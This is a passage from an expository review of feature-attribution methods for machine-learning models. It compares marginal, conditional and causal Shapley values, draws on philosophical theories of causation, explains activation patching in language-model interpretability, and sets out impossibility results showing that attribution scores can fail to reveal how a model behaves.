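Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version. They point out that many different formulas give identical outputs on all the data. In the copied-feature example, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ are three such formulas. For the input $(1,1)$, their marginal scores are $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(50.5, -50)$, while the conditional scores are $(0.25, 0.25)$ for all three. Frye and colleagues see this agreement as a strength, because models that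 behave alike on the data get the same explanation. They argue that the conditional score measures how the output depends on the information a feature carries, wherever the model gets that information.

One test of this used a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Further training penalized the network for depending on the sex column. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, yet the marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores stayed similar.

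The models $x_1$ and $101x_1 - 100x_2$ are the same for practical purposes only if the two columns can never differ. If a clerk mistypes $x_2$ and enters $(1,0)$, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 101. Unlike the conditional scores, the marginal scores reveal this danger, so the interventionists seem to be right that the marginal version measures an input's influence on this particular model.

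The conditional version comes closer to measuring predictive value. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the original model. Frye and colleagues show that this happens because, as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional scores come to depend only on how well the features predict the outcome. Two models that give the true probabilities therefore get the same conditional scores even if they use different features.

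### Indirect influence

Features that a model never reads can still matter in practice. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of redlining, in which a lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses postcodes, which largely reveal race in a segregated city. Race has no direct influence on the model's output, since the input has no race column to change, but Adler and colleagues say that it has indirect influence, meaning influence through related features.

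Overwriting race would not reveal this, and filling it in from the postcode would put back most of what the investigator had removed. Adler and colleagues therefore alter the other features until nobody could predict race from them. Suppose one of those features is income. For each percentile, they take the incomes at that percentile in each racial group and find the median of these. Everyone at that percentile of their own group gets this median as their new income. The incomes then have the same distribution in every group, and the procedure has changed them as little as possible. The investigator runs the original model, without retraining, on the altered data. The indirect influence of feature $i$ is the loss of accuracy:

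$$II(i) = \text{acc}(\text{original data}) - \text{acc}(\text{data with } i \text{ obscured}).$$

Suppose the model in the copied-feature example has to predict $x_1$. Obscuring $x_2$ requires altering $x_1$ until it no longer reveals $x_2$, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. By this measure, $x_2$ matters as much as $x_1$.

The method obscures one feature at a time, so a combination of altered features might still reveal race. It also measures accuracy over a whole dataset and can't explain a single decision. In *Disentangling Influence*, Marx, Phillips and Friedler (2019) extend the approach to individual predictions.

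"Influence" here includes both causation and correlation. In redlining, there may be a causal path if discrimination affects where people live and where they live affects the loan. But the accuracy would fall by just as much if race and postcode were correlated for some other reason. The measure shows that the model's accuracy depends on information about race, but showing that race is a cause of the decisions requires further evidence.

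### A dilemma

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

The conditional version requires a model of how the features occur together. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ combinations to condition on, and few rows of data will match the input on more than a handful of features, so the investigator has to estimate the missing distributions. Errors in those estimates affect the scores. This is still a problem. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two software packages for conditional scores give no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

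Even with perfect estimates, the scores would depend on which features are listed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. $A$ and $B$ are independent coin flips, and both are 1 in the input. Each gets a conditional score of 0.375. If $C$, an exact copy of $B$, is added to the list of features, the score of $A$ rises to about 0.417, while $B$ and $C$ get about 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model's behaviour has not changed, but two auditors who list different features would report different scores for $A$.

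The marginal version avoids both problems, but it runs the model on inputs that could not occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Keeping the first two and drawing the third at random almost always breaks that rule, and training does little to determine the model's output on inputs that break it. Such outputs can distort the scores. In a simulated test by Frye and colleagues, between a quarter and two-thirds of the marginal explanations were wrong, depending on the noise in the data.

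*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps intervention but stays close to the data. This may avoid the worst of both problems when features are only loosely related, but it can't when one feature is an exact copy of the other. The only realistic input with $x_2 = 1$ is then $(1,1)$, so any method that uses only realistic inputs must assign 0.25 to the unread feature.

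### Adding the causes behind the data

Correlation alone doesn't show what would happen to one feature if another changed. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, therefore add a causal graph of the world, which shows which real features affect which others. They define

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

This formula resembles that of Janzing and colleagues, but its intervention changes the real features rather than the numbers fed to the model. For example, setting the season to winter makes low temperatures likely, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

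The scores in the copied-feature example now depend on why the features match. Each pair in the table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The last column uses an asymmetric version, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

| Why the features match | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Causal, causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
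| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| A common cause | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

The causal method gives credit to the feature the model does not use, $x_2$, only if it affects the one the model uses, $x_1$. Heskes and colleagues divide each score into a direct part, which comes from inserting the feature's own value, and an indirect part, which comes from the resulting change in the features still missing. The entire score of $x_2$ is indirect when $x_2$ causes $x_1$.

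Rozenfeld uses such values to criticise the conditional method. With two features, each conditional score is the average of that feature's causes-first scores under the two opposite causal directions. In the table, the average of $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ is $(0.25, 0.25)$. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation in both directions. This is a strong objection to reading conditional scores as causal effects, but it doesn't refute Frye and colleagues, who claim only to measure information.

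Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores are nearly the same for both days and give almost all the credit to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal scores reflect this by dividing the credit between season and temperature, and they differ between the two days. The asymmetric scores give most of the credit to season.

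Giving root causes priority makes the asymmetric scores sensitive to small changes in the graph. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 0.25. Adding an arrow of strength zero from the first feature to the second has no effect on the data, but it changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

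*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticizes the ordinary causal version too, because it sometimes sets an effect before its cause, which is not how the data arose. The paper proposes intervening on the graph's arrows instead.

All these methods need causal knowledge that users may not have. Heskes and colleagues ask for less than a full causal graph. Users supply a rough causal order and judge whether features of equal rank affect each other or share a hidden cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from data. This can help in some cases, but all three rows of the table above fit the same data, so no method could tell them apart without an experiment or outside knowledge.

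### Matching the version to the question

The marginal version measures how the output changes, on average, when someone overwrites an input. The conditional version measures how our expectation of the output changes when we learn a feature's value. We need the causal version to find out what would happen to the output if someone changed the feature in the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions should depend on the application.

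Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) make a similar argument in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, using one model, $f = x_1$, in two settings. In a court, $x_1$ is whether a convict has reoffended and $x_2$ is race, and they want $x_1$ to get all the credit, to show that the model itself has no racial bias. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity, and they want obesity to get some credit because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk of a heart attack.

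Neither case is quite as clear as they suggest. A defendant worried about indirect influence would want to know how closely criminal records track race, which the marginal scores do not show. The patient's question is causal. If obesity and a high heart rate merely shared a cause, losing weight would not help, but the conditional score for obesity would be the same. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive, but use conditional scores because causal knowledge is often unavailable. They split each score into an interventional part and a part due to dependence between features, to show how much each contributes.

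Readers can't assume which version a paper uses. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default.

Sarpong and Commey therefore call a Shapley value underdetermined if it is reported without its value function. In their checklist, they ask researchers to state the baseline, the value function and any known problems, such as correlated features. They also warn against treating a disagreement between two methods as a fact about the model unless both methods removed features in the same way.

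For tables of data, they recommend using marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional scores when the correlation is structural and meaningful, for example when one column is a function of another. Conditional scores also depend most on which columns the investigator counts in these cases, so anyone who reports them should list the columns and say which ones duplicate each other.

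## The case that influence needs a working path inside the network

Marginal, conditional and causal scores all compare one output of a model with another, so they can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different routes. The two copies of the report in the worked example show how this can matter. Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and pass on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we write such a unit as $r(z) = \max(0, z)$, then for features that are 0 or 1,

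$$\max(a,b) = a + r(b-a) = r(a+b) - r(a+b-1).$$

The two expressions on the right each describe a small network. In the first, $a$ goes straight to the output, while $b$ passes through a unit that $a$ can switch off. With both copies in the file, this unit gives 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from $a$, and $b$ would contribute only if $a$ were absent. In the second network, $a$ and $b$ have the same connections and both contribute. Both networks give the same output for each of the four possible inputs, so no removal test with a baseline of zeros and ones can distinguish them.

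On the mechanistic view, this difference bears on whether $b$ influenced the output. A change in the output shows that the output depends on a feature but not how, and anyone who claims influence should be able to trace the process. The view is named after mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field partly by its explanations, which identify the mechanisms that made something happen. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that some researchers also ask for a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs. But the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out. Philosophers have worked out in more detail what it could mean for a cause to be connected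 to its effect.

### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence in Lewis's sense, and the other is production, in which the cause helps to bring the effect about. They usually occur together, but each can occur without the other.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering doesn't depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Now suppose Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy is her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot Suzy down, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, she never learns of it, and nothing passes from it to her. Hall calls this double prevention,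 because one event prevents another that would have prevented a third. When Hall informally polled people, they disagreed about whether Billy's shot was a cause of the bombing.

Hall argues that double prevention conflicts with three plausible principles about causes. The first is that a continuous chain of intermediate events connects a cause to its effect. The second is that whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. The third is that if $c$ causes $d$ and $d$ causes $e$, then $c$ causes $e$. The second principle fails because, if the enemy's base had been about to call the pilot home, Suzy would never have been in danger and Billy's shot would not have been a cause of the bombing, even though the shot and her flight would have been exactly the same. Hall keeps all three principles as truths about production, and treats dependence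 as a separate kind of causation that does not obey them. Omissions, in which something fails to happen, can be causes only in the sense of dependence.

The first of the two small networks is like the bottle example. Feature $a$ produces the output, but the output does not depend on $a$, because $b$ would have produced it if $a$ had been absent. Hall thinks production is the more central notion, but doesn't deny that dependence is causal, since we rely on it to explain events and to decide what to do.

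### Causes that send no signal

Phil Dowe's theory in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004) is stricter. It defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object with a conserved quantity, such as momentum. In a causal interaction, two such paths meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity. A rock thrown at a window carries momentum to the glass. If a person doesn't throw a rock, no such process connects them to the intact window, so under Dowe's theory, not throwing the rock doesn't cause the window to stay intact.

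Dowe calls such cases "quasi-causation." Roughly, he defines the absence of $A$ as quasi-causing $B$ if something else, $x$, caused $B$, and $A$ would have prevented $B$ by interacting with $x$.

The retraction in the worked example fits this definition closely. The second part of the model, $2c(1-d)$, is the same as $2r(c-d)$ when the features are 0 or 1. With the witness statement in the file and no retraction, the unit receives

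$$(1 \times c) + (-1 \times d) = 1 + 0 = 1.$$

The whole sum comes from $c$, because the empty retraction slot, $d = 0$, sends no signal in this network. If $d$ had been 1, it would have cancelled the contribution of $c$. In Dowe's terms, the statement caused 2 of the output's 3 points, and the missing retraction quasi-caused those same 2 points.

*Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee, 2004) argues that no absence causes anything, although people often talk as if absences were causes. In its example, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids, but she stops and they die. Most people would count her failure as a cause. But the orchids would also have lived if a stranger on the other side of the world had watered them, or if a cow had wandered in and flicked water over them with its tail. If an absence is a cause whenever the death depends on it, all these absences are causes. People single out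 Flora's failure because she normally waters the orchids, and in other cases because the person had a duty to act. Beebee argues that such standards have no place in an account of what causes what. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with language models, because a prompt lacks countless sentences that would have changed the output.

Beebee still accepts that the orchids died because Flora did not water them. An explanation can give information about an event's causal history without naming a cause, for instance by describing what would have happened if Flora had watered the plants. Likewise, "the output is 3 because there is no retraction" can be a true explanation even if the absence caused nothing.

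Schaffer replies in *Causation by Disconnection* that causes often have no physical connection to their effects. In many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch holding back the spring that fires the gun, but supplies none of the energy that drives the bullet. Dowe accepts that holding someone's head under water quasi-causes their death, because it kills by keeping oxygen away. He argues that this matters little in practice, because quasi-causes serve equally well as evidence, as explanations and as means to an end, and we often can't tell them from causes. But a notion of influence that excludes shootings and drownings is of little use for finding what was responsible for an outcome.

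The same applies to networks. Many of a network's weights are negative, so a feature can raise the output by suppressing a unit that would have lowered it. An account that counted only positive signals from feature to output would miss these features.

### Tracing a path by patching

Researchers look for paths inside networks mainly by activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with the sentence openings "The manager" and "The managers", which a language model should continue with "is" and "are". To find out whether one component helps the model choose the verb, an investigator takes these steps:

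1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record $m$, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Subtract the first value of $m$ from the second.

If $h$ is the component's activation, the result is

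$$\text{IE}(h) = m(\text{manager};\ h \leftarrow h_{\text{managers}}) - m(\text{manager}).$$

This is the component's indirect effect, the portion of the word change's effect that passes through that component. Suppose $m$ is −4 for "The manager" and 3 for "The managers", and patching one component raises it from −4 to −1. The indirect effect is then 3, out of a total difference of 7.

The second input determines what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows which handle the language. The test misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if the model needs them.

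Investigators can also intervene without a second prompt, most simply by setting the activation to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is arbitrary and can take the model far from its usual activations. Mueller points out that zero makes more sense for units that are normally at zero. Investigators can instead use the component's mean activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input (resampling). These replacements remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every sentence in the sample had a singular subject, replacing an activation with its mean would preserve the information that the subject is singular, and the component would seem irrelevant to the choice of verb.

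The mean can also be a value that no input produces. Mueller repeats an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their mean is the centre. Investigators therefore face the problem of choosing a baseline again inside the network, for every component they test.

The two directions of patching also test different things. Putting an altered activation into a normal run shows whether the component was necessary for the behaviour. Putting a normal activation into an altered run shows whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The first kind of patching shows that both components are necessary. The second finds only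 the later neuron, because its saved activation already reflects everything the early component did. A component can therefore be sufficient to restore an output even when it is only part of the path that produced it.

Even when both components matter, it may be unclear how they are arranged on the path. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and adjusts its strength. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the change to A reach only one chosen component at a time. If the change affects the output when it bypasses B, A has a direct connection to the output.

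### Why dependence may not carry along a chain

Such links do not always form a path of influence. The output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) gives an example from an early draft of Hall's paper. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life.

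Hitchcock writes this as a set of equations. Let $F$, $D$ and $S$ be 1 if the boulder falls, the hiker ducks and the hiker survives. Then

$$D = F, \qquad S = \max(1-F,\ D).$$

In the actual case, $F$, $D$ and $S$ are all 1. Setting $D$ to 0 while the boulder still falls makes $S$ equal to 0, so survival depends on ducking. Setting $F$ to 0 also makes $D$ equal to 0, but $S$ stays at 1. The boulder creates a danger along one route and removes it along another by causing the ducking, so the two effects cancel.

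In a network, a feature can likewise feed two units whose effects on the output cancel. Removing the feature then leaves the output unchanged, although patching either unit has a large effect. Mueller cites Halpern's sufficient conditions for C to depend on A when B depends on A and C depends on B. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C must go through B. Mueller thinks single neurons rarely meet these conditions, because a network usually has many routes around any one neuron. The complete set of activations that one layer passes to the next can meet the second condition, but it is too large to interpret easily.

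Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had earlier looked for the components that lead it to continue a numbered list with "4" after "1", "2" and "3". They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into patterns that people can interpret. Researchers call these patterns features, but "detectors" avoids confusion with input features. One detector in the model's attention layers responded to sequences in general and promoted the next item. Nothing led into this detector in the published diagram, so the diagram did not explain how the model had detected a sequence in the text.

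Mueller repeated the analysis but measured effects on the sequence detector's activation instead of on the model's choice of the next word. This revealed the missing steps. Detectors for particular numbers fed detectors for runs of numbers in any order, which fed detectors for increasing runs. In a parallel chain, detectors for all commas fed detectors for commas within lists of numbers. The results also showed that the sequence detector responded mainly to sequences of numbers, so it was less general than its description suggested.

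The new diagram also included detectors for numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than the way the model continues lists. Mueller describes this as a trade-off, because keeping only the components that measurably change the output removes steps that explain how the model produced it, but keeping every local link makes the diagram too large to understand. The case shows that a component with no measurable effect on the output can still belong to the explanation. It can't show how often diagrams omit such steps, since it covers one detector in a small model and Mueller labelled the detector's inputs by hand.

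### Is a path more than dependence?

Dowe's theory gives clear answers about rocks because momentum is conserved. Mueller suggests that the running state might play a similar role in models that carry one from word to word, but leaves open what could play that role in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Activations are a poor candidate because they aren't conserved. A unit can send its full value to thousands of other units at once, and a unit with a positive constant term can be active when all its inputs are zero.

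The hardware doesn't distinguish an absent feature from a present one either. A computer's memory stores both 0 and 1 as physical states, and the chip normally reads and multiplies both. At that level, the missing retraction is as well connected to the output as the witness statement is.

Whether $d = 0$ sends a signal depends on how the column is coded. If the column recorded whether the statement still stands, with $s = 1 - d$, the same unit would be $r(c + s - 1)$. The file would have $s = 1$, which adds 1 to the sum, so the column would now send a signal even though the files and outputs are the same as before. Some networks contain units that make this conversion by being active when something is absent.

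If a path means only a chain of changes, a removal test that finds an effect already guarantees one. Each layer of an ordinary network computes its activations from those of the layer before. If removing a feature left all the activations in some layer unchanged, everything after that layer would be unchanged too, including the output. So when the output changes, something in every layer has changed. Nothing in a network corresponds to a bomber with no link to the fight that saved it, and the demand for a path can't overturn a removal test that found an effect. The demand matters more when a test finds no effect, because a backup or a cancelling route may be hiding a working path.

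But investigators find these paths by intervening, and Hitchcock's definition of an "active route" suggests that the paths themselves can be defined in terms of dependence. A route from a cause to an effect is active if the effect depends on the cause when we hold everything on the other routes at its actual value. In the first small network, $a + r(b-a)$, we hold the backup unit at 0 and set $a$ to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the route from $a$ is active. Setting $b$ to 0 changes nothing, so the route from $b$ is inactive. In the second network, the same test finds active routes from both. These results seemed to require a separate notion of production, but we can get them from dependence alone if we hold some of the network fixed.

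The verdicts depend on which parts of the process an investigator includes. Hitchcock finds no active route from the boulder's fall to the hiker's survival, but one appears if we add a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. We then have to imagine that the boulder never fell but is there anyway, so the hiker has no warning and dies. Hitchcock sets this aside as too far-fetched. In a network, the equivalent is an ordinary patching experiment, in which an investigator removes a feature from the input but keeps a unit that responds to it active. It is a further question whether this combination of activations is evidence about the network's normal operation, much like the question about husbands who have never married.

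A defender of the mechanistic view can read the paths of a two-input unit directly from its weights. In a large network, however, a signal can reach a component that makes no use of it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic information that their task did not require. To find out whether later components use the information, researchers usually have to change it and see what happens. Mueller also concludes that methods based on dependence remain the most practical for networks, because the alternatives are hard to apply and researchers can change any activation.

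The mechanistic view is more convincing when it describes what dependence leaves unexplained. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, from its causal role, the operation it performs. The same change in output may be consistent with several roles. When researchers briefly silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so the immediate effect did not reliably show what the region itself did.

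*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that opposing the study of mechanisms to the study of behaviour is misleading, because evidence about behaviour helps researchers propose mechanisms. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform and working out what an intervention should and should not change. Suppose a component carries the grammatical number of the subject. Patching its activation from "The managers" into "The manager" should then favour "are", while patching it from "The director" should leave the verb unchanged. If both patches change the verb, the component affects the output but has some other role.

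## The case that attribution scores cannot support conclusions about a model

Sceptics object to how people use attribution scores, whereas the disagreement so far has been about what the scores should measure. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer whether a classifier uses a hospital's logo. Sceptics argue that neither answer follows from the scores, even if everyone agrees on the baseline and the investigator makes no errors.

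Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose single feature has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. An output of 2 is the highest this model can give, but the person might conclude from the score that a higher $x$ would raise it.

Another of their examples is a model that multiplies independent features, each with mean 0. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets a score of 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the smaller feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by 1%.

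People do draw such conclusions. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output on the input minus the model's output on the baseline (or its average output, if there are many baselines). A method is linear if the scores it gives for a sum of models are the sums of the scores it gives for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope with respect to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

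Two models can have identical attribution scores for an input but behave in opposite ways near it. Someone who sees only the scores can do no better than guess which behaviour the model has.

Two small models of a loan score show how this happens. Let $x$ be income in units of £10,000, and let $r(z) = \max(0, z)$ as before. The rising model is $f(x) = x$, and the turning model is $f(x) = 2x - 3r(x-4)$. The applicant earns £60,000, and the baseline is an income of zero.

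| Income | £0 | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 | £70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Turning model | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

There is only one feature, so any complete method must give it the whole difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output, which is $6 - 0 = 6$ for both models. But a raise of £10,000 would help the applicant under the rising model and hurt them under the turning one.

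The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose a model adds up ten terms, each a function of one feature, and each term either rises or turns in this way. There are 1,024 such models, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients give all of them the same scores, although any two of them respond differently to an increase in at least one feature.

A score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, either. The term $x - 2r(x-3)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 6$, so the feature scores zero at $x = 6$. But the term is falling there, so a small change in the feature would change the output. A developer who looks for spurious features only among those with non-zero scores could miss this one.

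To state the result formally, let $\Phi(f)$ be the list of scores that model $f$ gets at the input. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be two sets of models that behave differently near that input, for instance those whose output falls as income rises and those whose output rises. A test $T$ takes the scores and returns a probability of answering "$H_1$". Its specificity and sensitivity are its worst-case chances of being right on each set:

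$$\text{spec} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \bigl[1 - T(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sens} = \inf_{f \in H_1} T(\Phi(f)).$$

If a model in $H_0$ and a model in $H_1$ share the scores $s$, the test must treat them alike. Its specificity is then at most $1 - T(s)$ and its sensitivity at most $T(s)$, so

$$\text{spec} + \text{sens} \le 1.$$

Ignoring the scores and answering "$H_1$" with a fixed probability $p$ gives a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which also add up to 1. In this sense, the scores are no better than guessing. The rest of the proof shows that pairs of models with the same scores exist.

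### When the result applies

Such pairs exist only if the class of possible models is rich enough. In the loan example, the turning model has to offset at lower incomes what it does near £60,000. A linear model can't do this. If $f(x) = \beta x$, the score is $\beta(x - x')$, and dividing by $x - x'$ gives the slope everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the richness they need as moderate and easily satisfied by neural networks. For incomes of zero or more, two hidden units are enough to build the turning model. The baseline also has to lie outside the region the question is about, to leave room for the offset.

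In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how rich a model class can be before explanations stop being informative. They start with all the models in a class that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. By this standard, marginal SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of small depth.

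Background knowledge about the model can therefore make the scores informative. If the applicant knew that the loan score never changes by more than 1 per £10,000, a total rise of 6 over £60,000 would mean that it rises by exactly 1 for every £10,000, which rules out the turning model. The applicant still wouldn't know what happens above £60,000 without also knowing that the slope changes slowly. Günther and colleagues suspect that a model allows useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is simple. If so, this is a problem for methods promoted mainly for their use on complex models.

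The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the models people train come in such pairs, or that scores mislead about most of them. Training on real data could favour functions that rise steadily. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained neural networks, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. This finding is more worrying for practitioners than the theorem, though it depends on the networks and tasks tested.

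### Which methods it covers

The theorem applies to marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether it also applies to conditional SHAP. It does not apply to LIME, plain gradients or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input).

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. The gradient is the slope at the applicant's income, so it distinguishes the rising model from the turning one. But Günther and colleagues show that if we know only that a model is differentiable, its gradient at one input gives no information about its predictions at other inputs.

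Leave-one-out effects are not complete, as the example with two copies of a report showed, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to plain occlusion. But its construction still works, because it needs completeness only for functions of one feature, and for those functions the leave-one-out effect is the whole difference in output. Replacing an income of £60,000 with zero lowers the output by 6 in both loan models. Similarly, if covering part of an X-ray lowers the probability of pneumonia, this doesn't show whether slightly darkening that part would lower or raise it.

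The leave-one-out effect of 6 correctly measures, for both models, how much the output changes when someone replaces this income with zero, so the objection that the score measures nothing useful does not apply here. Shapley values can fail to measure the effect of such a replacement when features interact, as happened with the two copies of the report.

### Rankings that change with the training run

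A conclusion that holds for one model may fail for its successor. Developers retrain their models, and training usually involves some randomness, such as random starting weights. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this does to rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP score across a dataset. They define three properties that one might want a ranking to have:

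- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: for any two features, it puts one above the other. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated (collinear) and equally good models rank them in opposite orders. The copied feature from the discussion of marginal and conditional scores is the simplest case. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ are equally accurate. Marginal scores put $x_1$ first for $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ first for $f = x_2$. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say $x_1$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $x_1$ first for both models, so it is not faithful to $f = x_2$.

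Caraker and colleagues also show why we should expect such pairs of models. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their columns inside any model gives another model with the same average error and the two importances exchanged.

Conditional scores avoid the contradiction for exact copies because they give both copies the same score in every model. If the correlation is just below 1, the scores are no longer equal in every model, and the argument applies again if the features have equal effects and symmetric causal positions.

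The instability also shows up in real data. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models, each made of many small decision trees, on a standard breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. High correlation alone was not enough to cause this, since another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance flipped only 2% of the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that flipped more than 10% of the time. A set of real consumer loans had no such pair.

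The test data also changed from run to run, which explains part of the breast cancer result. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The core result assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. Their estimates of how unequal the scores become rest on further axioms about how tree models train, which fit real models less well. At a correlation of 0.9, the axioms imply that a model uses the dominant feature 5.3 times as often as its partner, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Lean caught two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms, but it can verify only that a conclusion follows from the axioms, not that the axioms describe real training.

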